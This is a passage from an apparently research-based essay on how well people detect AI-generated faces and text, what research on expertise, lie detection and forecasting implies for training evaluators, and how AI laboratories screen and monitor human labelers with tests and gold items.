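Taken alone, face recognition predicted scores on the face test about as well as object recognition did. But people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, and in models that allowed for this overlap and for noise in the tests, only object recognition was a significant predictor. It accounted for 14% to 23% of the stable differences between people's scores, depending on the model, so most of the skill remains unexplained.

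In Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery*, published in January 2026, Gauthier said that "even technology training" did not help people judge the faces. The study's evidence for this is indirect, because it did not train anyone and measured experience with a seven-question survey about people's familiarity with AI, their use of it and their confidence in spotting its output.

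The first study's result also depends on leaving out careless participants. Chow and colleagues replaced everyone who failed an attention check, such as a trial with a cartoon face. In their *Supplemental information*, they repeated the analysis on the first 250 people, whether or not they passed the checks, and the standardised effect of object recognition fell from 0.49 to 0.17. In the second study it fell only from 0.40 to 0.36, which makes that study the better evidence.

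A correlation of 0.20 is of little use to an employer, who would learn much more from a sample of the task than from a test of the ability behind it. People in the second study averaged 64.6% on the face test, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth on object recognition would average about 68% on the face test. The top tenth on the face test itself would average about 77% on a retake, if the retest correlation of 0.70 holds.

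In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent and predicted by object recognition ability*, Gauthier (2026) paired newer AI faces, generated by ChatGPT-4o, with poor webcam photographs in two studies of 68 and 101 people. Most participants could tell the two kinds of face apart but mistook the AI faces for the real ones. People who were better at recognizing objects were more likely to label the faces correctly, even after adjustment for general intelligence. An evaluator could similarly notice that one of two proofs is unusually smooth and trust it for that reason.

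### Recognising AI-written text

Intelligence did matter in a study of text. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) showed 96 short news and science items to 194 Americans aged 18 to 34. People had written half of the items and ChatGPT 3.5 the rest. Participants were right 57% of the time, and their sensitivity (d′) averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.56.

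Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.26 with this many texts, so nearly 80% of the variance seems to reflect real differences between people on that day. Some of those differences may have been in effort, since anyone who clicked at random would have a d′ near zero. Nobody took the test twice, so the results don't show whether the differences last.

Chein and colleagues measured fluid intelligence with nine puzzles from Raven's matrices, in which people complete a visual pattern. They call its link to sensitivity strong. By their figures, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the puzzles had a d′ about 0.17 higher, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3. This correlation is clearly higher than the 0.08 for general intelligence in the face study, but an employer who hired by Raven's scores would still make many mistakes. Empathy did not predict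 sensitivity. Heavy users of smartphones and social media mistook more AI texts for human ones, though their overall sensitivity was not significantly lower.

Practice made a far larger difference in an experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. They paid freelancers to read 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, and explain each verdict. Four freelancers who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing. Five who regularly used the models for work such as editing and copywriting flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second.

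Only one of the researchers' first five recruits did almost perfectly, and that person edited AI-written text every day. The researchers then found four more people with a similar background, and all four did about as well. The background therefore predicted success in people they had not yet tested, so they were not simply labelling the winners as experts, even though the sample was only nine people. The two perfect debate records were picked out afterwards, so they cannot show that anything predicted success in advance.

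Russell and colleagues then gave the five experts four more batches, each with 30 AI articles and 30 human ones. One batch came from a different company's model and one from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. For the last batch, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues the experts had said they relied on.

| AI articles flagged | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding known clues |
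|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Annotator 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| Annotator 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| Annotator 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Annotator 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Over the first three batches, Annotator 3 flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 2% of the human ones, so an employer would have had no reason to doubt this annotator. But Annotator 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and had trouble with o1-pro, which used both. Annotator 2 had a milder problem in the Claude batch, wrongly flagging 30% of the human articles. This annotator looked for words that AI models overuse, but did not know which ones Claude favoured.

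High reliability on one model's output doesn't guarantee that a test will rank evaluators the same way on the next model's. An evaluator who has learned where one system tends to go wrong could do worse on another. An employer would need to add test items from each new model and check whether the ranking holds.

### One skill or several

The studies reached conflicting results on both intelligence and experience. The tests may explain some of the conflict over intelligence. Chow and colleagues had no separate measure of fluid intelligence, and their paper-folding puzzles also depended on object recognition, so some of the effect they attributed to object recognition may have come from reasoning. Chein and colleagues did not measure object recognition, which may affect scores on Raven's matrices because they are visual puzzles. Still, it is hard to see how object recognition would help anyone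 judge the authorship of a news item.

The results on experience are easier to reconcile because the kinds of experience differ. People can use AI often or spend hours on social media without examining AI output. Editing AI-written prose for a living requires examining it, and gives editors practice with the kind of material in the test. Similarly, knowledge of vulnerabilities predicted the performance of the code reviewers in the previous section better than years of programming did.

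The simplest explanation is that different kinds of material call for different skills. Fine visual discrimination helps with faces, while reasoning and close familiarity help with prose. Reasoning may matter across a wider range of written work, since fluid intelligence also predicted who overcame wrong AI answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. But none of these studies tested the same people on both faces and articles, so they cannot show whether people who excel at one also excel at the other.

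An employer could check whether skill at catching errors in code carries over to proofs by giving applicants two tests, say one with 40 errors in code and one with 40 errors in proofs. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.80 and the scores correlate at 0.30. Dividing 0.30 by 0.80 to correct for noise gives a true correlation of about 0.38. If true catch rates average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both kinds of work, applicants in the top tenth on the code test would catch an average of about 74% of errors in code but only 59% in proofs. The employer would then need a separate test for proofs.

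### Super-recognisers and baggage screeners

Super-recognisers are people with exceptional memory for faces, and police forces have used them to identify suspects in camera footage. Researchers find them with tests such as the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people study a few unfamiliar faces and then pick them out under new lighting and from new angles. In *Face recognition’s practical relevance*, the Cambridge test’s reliability was 0.88 among 203 Australian students, higher than that of the AI Face Test.

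This ability carries over only weakly to AI faces. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 other people (ANU, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, 2026). Each participant judged 200 images, half of them real (PsyPost, *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*). The super-recognisers scored 57.3% on average and the others 50.7% (Science Focus, *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*). Dunn, White and colleagues concluded that AI faces are more average than real ones and that super-recognisers are sensitive to this (paper cited in UNSW's *AI Faces Test*).

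Even that small lead may depend on the images. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) covers a study of 664 people in which super-recognisers did no better than chance on faces from StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator used in the AI Face Test. But the Taiwanese study *Subjective Face Recognition Ability Is Linked to Objective Face Memory* found that people who reported less trouble recognising faces were better at identifying real faces. This agrees with the simple correlation of 0.20 in the Vanderbilt data.

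Some ordinary participants in the Australian study beat the super-recognisers, and Science Focus suggests there may be "super-AI-face-detectors" with a separate talent. Luck alone could explain a few of them. If all 89 had a true accuracy of 50.7%, about three would score above 57.3% on 200 images by chance.

Airport security is a closer parallel to reviewing AI output, because screeners look for a rare danger among many harmless items. Psychologists in Zurich developed the X-Ray Object Recognition Test to help select screeners. Candidates look at X-ray images of bags and decide whether each contains a gun or a knife. The weapon may lie at an awkward angle or behind other objects, and some bags are more cluttered than others. Most people already know what guns and knives look like, so untrained candidates can take the test, and their scores depend more on visual ability than on knowledge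 of weapons.

Airports can also check whether such a test predicts performance on the job. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags during normal shifts and records whether the screener reports them. These pictures work as gold items, so an airport can correlate candidates' test scores with their catch rates months later. An employer who plants errors in AI output in the same way would need someone to remove them before the work goes out.

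### The dispute over gifted lie detectors

Research on lie detection is a reason not to assume that high scorers have a special talent. In a well-known experiment that Science News' *Deception Detection* recounts, about 500 Secret Service agents, polygraph examiners and judges watched ten one-minute clips of nurses describing the pleasant nature films they claimed to be watching. Half the nurses were actually watching gruesome medical films. Researchers later looked for exceptional lie detectors among some 12,000 professionals and named 29 "wizards".

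In a search this large, some people will get impressive scores by luck. If 12,000 people guessed on ten clips, about 130 would get at least nine right, and about seven of those would get at least eight right on a second set of ten.

In 2008 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo tested the idea on a much larger scale. They pooled 247 samples with 12,704 judges and compared the spread of the judges' scores with the spread that luck would produce. If people judge 20 statements each, with an even chance of being right, luck gives their percentage scores a variance of 125 (a standard deviation of 11.2 points). An observed variance of 126 would leave only 1 for real differences, so people's true accuracy would have a standard deviation of one point. Bond and DePaulo found that the standard deviation of true accuracy was less than one point, and that the best judges did no better than luck would predict.

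*It's the deceiver, not the receiver* describes other checks that led to the same conclusion. The reliability of judges' accuracy was about 0.13. At that level, someone who scores 80% when the average is 50% has an expected true accuracy of 54%, and a test would have to be about 27 times as long to reach a reliability of 0.8. Judges who did well on lies did not tend to do well on truths, which they would have done if they could tell the two apart. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people than in how well they detected lies.

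Maureen O'Sullivan, who had helped to identify the wizards, objected that most of the pooled studies had students judge low-stakes lies. Such studies may be weak evidence about whether a few professionals are experts. The objection is partly sound, because rare experts hardly affect the overall spread in accuracy. If one judge in 1,000 were right 90% of the time and the rest guessed, the standard deviation of true accuracy would be only 1.3 points. Pigott and Wu questioned the statistical method of pooling standard deviations across studies. Bond and DePaulo (2008) replied to both criticisms in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*.

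Retesting individuals is a better way to settle whether lie-detection wizards exist. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons and planned to retest any experts. Two correctional officers qualified by scoring above 80% on the first test. The psychologist Aldert Vrij found no wizards among the officers he studied. As a group, they did better than participants in laboratory studies had, but he told Science News that "Nobody is 80 percent overall."

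Skilled evaluators of AI output may be less rare than gifted lie detectors, whom researchers have failed to find. An error in a proof or a program is in the text, where a reader can find and confirm it, but a good liar may give no visible sign of lying. The peer reviewers' scores on nine planted errors had a reliability of about 0.55, far above the 0.13 for judges of lies. Anyone who claims to have found exceptional evaluators should still compare the evaluators' scores with what luck alone would produce, as Bond and DePaulo did, and then test those people again on new material.

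None of these tests requires people to find a flaw in an argument. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy because their annotators seemed to rarely use it as a clue. In Flores Cruz's experiment, reading comprehension and working memory predicted success at finding inconsistencies, which makes them more plausible candidates for a screening test than memory for faces or shapes. An employer would still have to show that they predict errors caught on the job.

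## What expertise research says about when this skill can develop

Ability tests measure how well people do now, but not whether years of checking AI output would make them better. Practice does not improve every kind of judgement. Chess players improve a great deal with it, while stockbrokers with long careers still do poorly at picking shares. Research on expertise offers an explanation, with mixed implications for people who check AI output.

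### Regular cues and prompt feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The situation must offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable connection to whatever the person is judging, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them. The two had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts with good intuitions, such as fire commanders.

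Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers who questioned them about specific cases identified the cues they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders do not meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect that information.

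Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands between patients, and so made his predictions come true. Code reviewers may face a milder version of this problem. If they flag sound code, its author will probably object the same day, but if they pass a bug, they may hear nothing for months. They could learn to flag less even if they already flag too little.

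Much error-checking is deliberate, since an evaluator can run a program or work through a proof line by line. But evaluators don't have time to check everything this way, so they often use intuition to decide where to look, as did the programmers who thought aloud about AI-written assertions. The two conditions therefore probably matter more for noticing errors than for confirming them.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different fields. His review found good performance among chess masters, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors and livestock judges, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts tended to do well when what they judged did not change, when the task was repetitive and when feedback was available. They did worse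 when predicting human behaviour. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

Checking AI output has features of both groups. A proof or program doesn't change while the evaluator examines it, and there is often an objective way to tell whether a step is wrong. But feedback is often late or missing. A programmer with a thorough set of tests learns about many mistakes within minutes, while someone who checks literature summaries may never learn which misreported findings they missed. Skill is therefore likely to develop faster in the kinds of checking that provide prompt feedback.

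Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts perform well and one of professions whose experts perform poorly. Kahneman and Klein take this as a sign that most professionals are expert in only part of their work. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. This is worrying for AI checking because fraudulent accounts are made to look right, and training on human approval can also favour output that looks right.

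### Scoring a judge by consistency

Inconsistency causes much of the error in expert judgement. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and tested it on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician whose judgements it was based on, because it applied the same weights to the evidence every time.

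Weiss and Shanteau built a score on this idea in 2003, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which needs no answer key:

CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination measures how much a judge's ratings differ between cases. Inconsistency measures how much they differ when the judge sees the same case again. If a judge rates each of k cases n times, the usual calculation is:

discrimination = n × sum of (case average − overall average)² ÷ (k − 1)

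inconsistency = sum of (rating − case average)² ÷ [k × (n − 1)]

Suppose three evaluators rate four AI-written reports twice, from 1 (surely sound) to 9 (surely flawed). The first two reports are flawed.

| | Report 1 (flawed) | Report 2 (flawed) | Report 3 (sound) | Report 4 (sound) | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator C | 8, 6 | 7, 9 | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 8.7 |
| Evaluator D | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 8, 7 | 7, 8 | 33.3 |
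| Evaluator E | 6, 4 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 6, 4 | 0.7 |

C's averages for the four reports are 7, 8, 2 and 3, which average 5. Their squared gaps from 5 add up to 26, so discrimination is 2 × 26 ÷ 3, or 17.3. Each of C's eight ratings is one point from the average for its report, so inconsistency is 8 ÷ 4, or 2, and the index is 8.7.

D scores almost four times as high as C but mistakes every flawed report for a sound one and every sound report for a flawed one. Perhaps D treats clumsy prose as a sign of error, and the two flawed reports happened to be the best written. A high score shows only that an evaluator responds consistently to something in the reports. A low score is more useful, because an evaluator like E, whose ratings vary as much on one report as between reports, cannot be telling flawed reports from sound ones.

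Unlike measures of agreement, the index never compares one rater with another, so it does not penalise the only person who finds an error. On tasks with known answers, its rankings correlated moderately with accuracy, at 0.46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 0.68 for 12 golfers putting at a target. An employer could use it to identify the least consistent evaluators, provided the repeats are far enough apart that nobody remembers the first rating. To tell C from D, the employer would still need some reports with known errors.

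### Finding good judges by their results

The best-documented search for skilled judges was in forecasting. From 2011, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as Bashar al-Assad still being president of Syria on a given date. The organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125.

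Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who had forecast in both of the first two years. Accuracy was consistent across questions, with a reliability of 0.88. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted an average of only 15 questions each. The two groups still differed clearly in accuracy for the rest of the two years.

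Rankings were less stable from one year to the next. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that people's leaderboard ranks correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. When researchers instead split each person's questions at random into two sets, accuracy on the two sets correlated at 0.75. The measures differ, but the gap suggests that a single season's results make people look more consistent than they are. A split-half correlation on a test can likewise overstate lasting differences between people.

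Track records predicted accuracy better than ability tests did. In Mellers and colleagues' data, the correlation with accuracy was 0.23 for Raven's matrices and about 0.2 for tests of political knowledge. The Raven's correlation fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. An employer who selects on reasoning ability may partly be choosing people who start well but lose their lead as others catch up.

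The organisers also tried to improve people's forecasts. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report randomly assigning volunteers to a 45-minute course on probability or no course, and to work alone or in a team. After the first year, they put the top 2%, 60 people whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams. The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions open at least a month.

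| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training lowered the score by 0.03 or 0.04 and teamwork by 0.07 or 0.08. The superforecasters did better still, by 0.09, but this figure combines the effects of choosing good people and giving them good teammates. To separate the two, the organisers would have had to leave some of the top forecasters in their old conditions.

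The superforecasters' later results suggest that both mattered. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no sign that the group's accuracy fell back towards the average in the second year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports some slippage, with roughly 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. If scores followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.44 between years, only about 14% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. With a correlation of 0.75, only 36% would. Stable individual skill alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 70%, unless the organisers used a much easier standard for keeping the status.

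Effort probably explains some of the rest. Superforecasters updated their forecasts as news came in, making an average of 7.8 per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes them as "partly discovered and partly created". If an employer selected evaluators the same way but left them to work alone, more of their lead would probably disappear.

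Much of the improvement came from greater consistency. In an analysis summarised by the blog Entropic Thoughts, untrained forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.21 and superforecasters 0.08, and less random noise accounted for about 0.08 of the 0.13 difference. The CWS index penalises the same kind of noise.

The tournament's organisers gave forecasters feedback that intelligence analysts usually lack. Questions had definite answers and stayed open for only about three months on average, and forecasters saw updated scores whenever one closed. The field otherwise looked bad for developing expertise, since intelligence analysts are on Shanteau's list of poor performers and Kahneman and Klein wrote that long-term political forecasts are close to impossible. An employer could use gold items to give evaluators similar feedback, and could ask them for the probability that each item is flawed.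 Probabilities contain more information than yes/no verdicts, so fewer items might be enough to tell evaluators apart.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

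Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that they had added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one and stop searching sooner. Reluctance raises the threshold for reporting and can leave sensitivity intact, but stopping sooner can also lower sensitivity. The studies used pictures and targets that people would recognise on sight, so the size of the effect could be quite different for flaws in an argument. Stopping early would be especially harmful in a long proof, where the mistake may be on the last page.

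A screening test in which half the items are flawed may therefore overstate how many errors people will catch at work. It can also rank people in the wrong order if some raise their thresholds more than others when errors become rare. The table shows two invented evaluators whose sensitivity stays the same.

| | Evaluator F | Evaluator G |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Criterion (c) in the test, half the items flawed | 0 | 0 |
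| Catch rate in the test | 84% | 88% |
| False alarm rate in the test | 16% | 12% |
| Criterion at work, 2% of items flawed | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Catch rate at work | 69% | 38% |
| False alarm rate at work | 7% | 0.3% |

G scores higher than F on the test but catches only about half as many errors at work. G is still better at telling flawed items from sound ones, and would catch about 82% of errors if G accepted as many false alarms as F. So the test ranked the two correctly on sensitivity but could not show how they would behave once errors became rare. The employer would have to learn that from their performance at work, and G might not be able to flag more items on request.

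If errors were as rare in the test as in the real work, the test would have to be very long. At an error rate of 2%, a test with 40 errors needs 2,000 items, and even at 10% it needs 400. An employer can instead use a short, error-rich test to measure sensitivity, then hide items with known answers in the normal work, as airports do with pictures of weapons in baggage scans. The employer has to add these items slowly, because if 2% of the work is flawed, planting one extra error in every 50 items roughly doubles the error rate, and the evaluator may start to look harder than usual.

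### Cues that go stale

The skill is also harder to learn when errors are rare. Suppose an evaluator checks 50 AI outputs a week for 50 weeks, and 2% are flawed. The evaluator catches half of the 50 flawed outputs and later finds out about one in five of the misses. They therefore have only five known misses a year to learn from. If the developer replaces the model every six months, they have only two or three for each model.

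By then the lessons may be out of date. The annotator who treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author was good at recognising AI-written articles until a newer model used both. An evaluator who has learned that a model's invented citations tend to have vague titles could fail in the same way when the next model invents citations with precise titles.

Some cues may stop being useful because raters act on them. If raters reject answers that show a certain sign of error, and the developer trains the next model on their ratings, the sign may disappear while some of the errors remain. Stock traders have a similar problem, because a pattern that predicts prices stops doing so once enough people trade on it. Chess masters can spend a decade learning patterns because the rules of chess don't change in the meantime.

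Deep domain expertise may last longer. A programmer who knows that 2100 is not a leap year can spot a function that gets it wrong, whichever model wrote it, because the cue is a mismatch between the output and the facts. This view is supported by a finding that code reviewers who knew about vulnerabilities were more likely to find an SQL injection, although people had written that code.

Subject knowledge seems to matter less in the forecasting studies, where political knowledge predicted accuracy only weakly. Atanasov and Himmelstein review an older study of political experts in which calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) within an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. Some habits of judgement therefore seem to carry over between subjects. But knowledge probably matters more in checking than in forecasting, because an evaluator can often settle whether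 a step is wrong, while forecasters have to judge what nobody can yet know.

Expertise will not help equally with every new kind of error. Kahneman and Klein give the example of experienced firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding was damaged in a way they had never encountered. Similarly, a specialist who has spent 20 years reading colleagues' papers has had no practice with the mistakes that only AI agents make.

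An experiment could measure how much expertise carries over to a new AI model. Researchers would recruit subject specialists who are new to AI output and less specialised evaluators with long experience of one model, matching the two groups on their sensitivity to that model's errors. Both groups would then check work from a new model, with no feedback and errors of similar difficulty. If domain expertise carries over better than learned cues, the specialists' sensitivity should fall less.

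## How AI laboratories and data vendors screen evaluators

Laboratories cannot wait years for evaluators to develop expertise, so they test applicants and then check their work. Research papers are a good source on these tests because researchers usually describe how they recruited the people who labelled their data. Many of those people judged how harmful a request was or which of two answers was better, and only some judged whether an answer was correct.

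### OpenAI's early tests

OpenAI's first projects of this kind had no answer key. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), its researchers sent written instructions and about 100 of their own example comparisons to Scale AI, a data-labeling company, whose labelers then compared texts written by a model. Many of the texts were so similar that no choice was clearly right, and the low agreement between people complicated Scale's quality control.

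*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) scored labelers by how often they preferred the same summary as the researchers did. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The average was 73%, and the figures ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85%. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%, but leaving out the labelers with poorer agreement "did not help". The researchers believed that much of the noise came from difficult, subjective comparisons. If so, low scores may have reflected taste or hard material more than poor judgement, and dropping the low scorers would not have removed many bad judges.

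OpenAI tested people who applied to label data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The applicants came from Scale AI and from Upwork, a website for freelancers.

| What applicants did | How OpenAI judged it | Approximate pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sensitive prompts and answers | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
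| Ranked several model answers by quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Wrote answers to sensitive prompts | Researchers' marks from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | Applicants' own assessment | None |

OpenAI did not apply the pass marks strictly and made the final choices subjectively. Its account of the selection omits the number of test items, so outsiders cannot estimate how reliable the scores were.

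These tests suited OpenAI's stated purpose of finding people who would notice sensitive content and respond to it well, but they are a weak precedent for choosing people who catch errors. A false statement might have affected how an applicant ranked an answer, but no part of the test asked applicants to find one. An applicant who noticed a mistake that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it. OpenAI also told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labeling the training data, and asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

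A later OpenAI project came much closer to testing for errors. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people judged AI solutions to competition mathematics problems one step at a time, producing PRM800K, a data set of about 800,000 labeled steps. Before the main phase, each labeler had to judge 30 questions on which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. OpenAI admitted only those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The score still measured agreement with researchers, but it mostly measured correctness too, because a step in a calculation is usually right or wrong regardless of taste.

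The labelers could see the correct final answer, though not a worked solution. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase ended in the right answer, while 74% of the individual steps were right. Labelers could therefore usually tell that a solution was wrong and had to find where it went wrong. People who are good at this may still accept a faulty proof when nobody has told them that the conclusion is false.

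### Short tests with lenient pass marks

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, April 2026) studied whether an AI system's explanation helps people judge its answer. Applicants for the experiment had to decide whether each of six AI solutions was correct and, if it was not, identify the step where it went wrong. Five of the solutions were to competition problems and one was to an easier arithmetic problem. To qualify, applicants had to be right on at least four of the five competition problems and on the arithmetic problem.

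Asking for the faulty step makes it harder to pass by guessing. If only the verdicts had counted, someone flipping a coin would have passed about 9% of the time. The test also resembled the work that followed, since the 19 people who were admitted went on to judge more AI answers to mathematics problems.

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) used slightly longer tests. The paper presents a collection of student questions for examining whether AI tutors harm learning, for example by giving answers too readily. Three groups of people checked the collection, and each person first had to score at least eight out of ten on a test. Of the 33 crowd workers who took it, 24 passed. But those workers only had to say whether a conversation matched the type of risk the researchers had assigned to it, so the test measured agreement with preset labels.

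The undergraduate version of the screening test came closer to measuring whether applicants could catch errors. It contained five sound science questions and five with factual errors, ambiguous wording or unrealistic difficulty, so an applicant who rejected all ten would have scored only five. Six of the seven undergraduates passed.

The table shows how much a laboratory can learn from tests of this length. It applies the reliability formula and the pass marks to a hypothetical group of applicants whose true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and who all get the easier arithmetic problem right. All items are assumed to be equally hard.

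| | *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Hazra and colleagues, crowd workers | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that distinguish applicants | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Correct answers needed | 23 | 8 | 4 |
| Reliability | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Chance of passing with a true accuracy of 65% | 12% | 26% | 43% |
| Chance of passing with a true accuracy of 85% | 93% | 82% | 84% |
| Average true accuracy of those who pass | 81% | 80% | 78% |

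All three tests fall short of the usual standard of 0.8 for judging individuals, and reaching it here would take about 71 items. The test with the five harder problems would admit more than 40% of applicants whose true accuracy is 65%. That would be a problem for a laboratory that relied on the test to find its best reviewers, though it may not matter much for an experiment that only needs people who can follow the mathematics.

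The lenient pass marks limit the benefit of screening as much as the test's length does. In this group, a perfectly reliable test with a pass mark of 75% would admit half the applicants, and their average accuracy would be only 83%. The 30-question test already achieves most of that improvement. A laboratory would have to reject more applicants to raise accuracy much further.

The crowd workers' 73% pass rate is also weak evidence that the test separated good workers from bad ones. If all 33 had the same true accuracy of 82%, about 24 would pass on average, and the other nine would fail by chance.

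In addition to the ten-item test, Hazra and colleagues had crowd workers label 15 practice items and required them to match the correct labels on at least 80%. Under the same assumptions, someone with a true accuracy of 65% would pass both tests about 5% of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 85% would pass both about two thirds of the time. A second short test therefore rejects more good applicants as well as more poor ones.

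Even a long screening test cannot show which evaluators are best if they all do about equally well. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents, reports that 32 trained annotators took a 100-item test before classifying papers. The pass mark was 95%, and all 32 scored between 95% and 98%. Such a test can confirm that everyone has understood the instructions.

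Those scores are even closer together than chance would usually make them. If each annotator had an independent 97% chance of getting each item right, about one in five would score 99 or 100, and about one in 12 would score below 95. No annotator scored in either range. Perhaps nearly everyone missed the same few items and got the rest right. In that case, most of the 100 items did not help rank the annotators, and a shorter test of harder items would have been more informative.

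Mistakes may also become harder to see as models improve, which is another reason to add test items from each new model. Zhu and colleagues used AI raters to measure how well explanations exposed wrong answers that the raters had accepted without an explanation. On school arithmetic, the raters rejected 72% of such answers after reading explanations from an early version of Tulu 3.1, a small model, but only 60% after reading explanations from a version trained further on preferences between answers. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give explanations that were less helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones. People may not react as AI raters do, however.

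The scoring method in that study would also suit a screening test. Zhu and colleagues sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater who saw no explanation judged it correctly. They then weighted the groups equally when scoring the judgements made with an explanation. Someone who accepts every answer would score 50% on this measure, however often the model is right. An employer could weight test items the same way so that easy, correct answers do not dominate the score.

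### Gold items, attention checks and cheating

An entry test cannot show whether people stay careful, so OpenAI kept testing its mathematics labelers. In each of the main phase's ten rounds, it mixed 10 to 20 gold problems at random into the ordinary work. It removed labelers whose quality fell too far and used the results to write teaching material about common mistakes.

A single round of gold items is weak evidence for removing a labeler. Suppose each round has 15 gold items and a labeler must get at least 12 right. A labeler whose true accuracy has fallen from 85% to 65% would fail about 83% of the time, but one still at 85% would fail about 18% of the time. If the laboratory waited for two rounds and required at least 23 out of 30, the first labeler would fail about 88% of the time and the second about 7%. Waiting makes the decision fairer, but it also gives a careless labeler another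 round to produce bad labels.

An attention check is a gold item that anyone who reads it should get right. Zhu and colleagues included an AI solution with an obvious error in each session, and all 19 participants rejected it. This is good evidence that they were reading, but almost no evidence that they could catch subtle errors. Testing that would require gold items as hard as the real ones.

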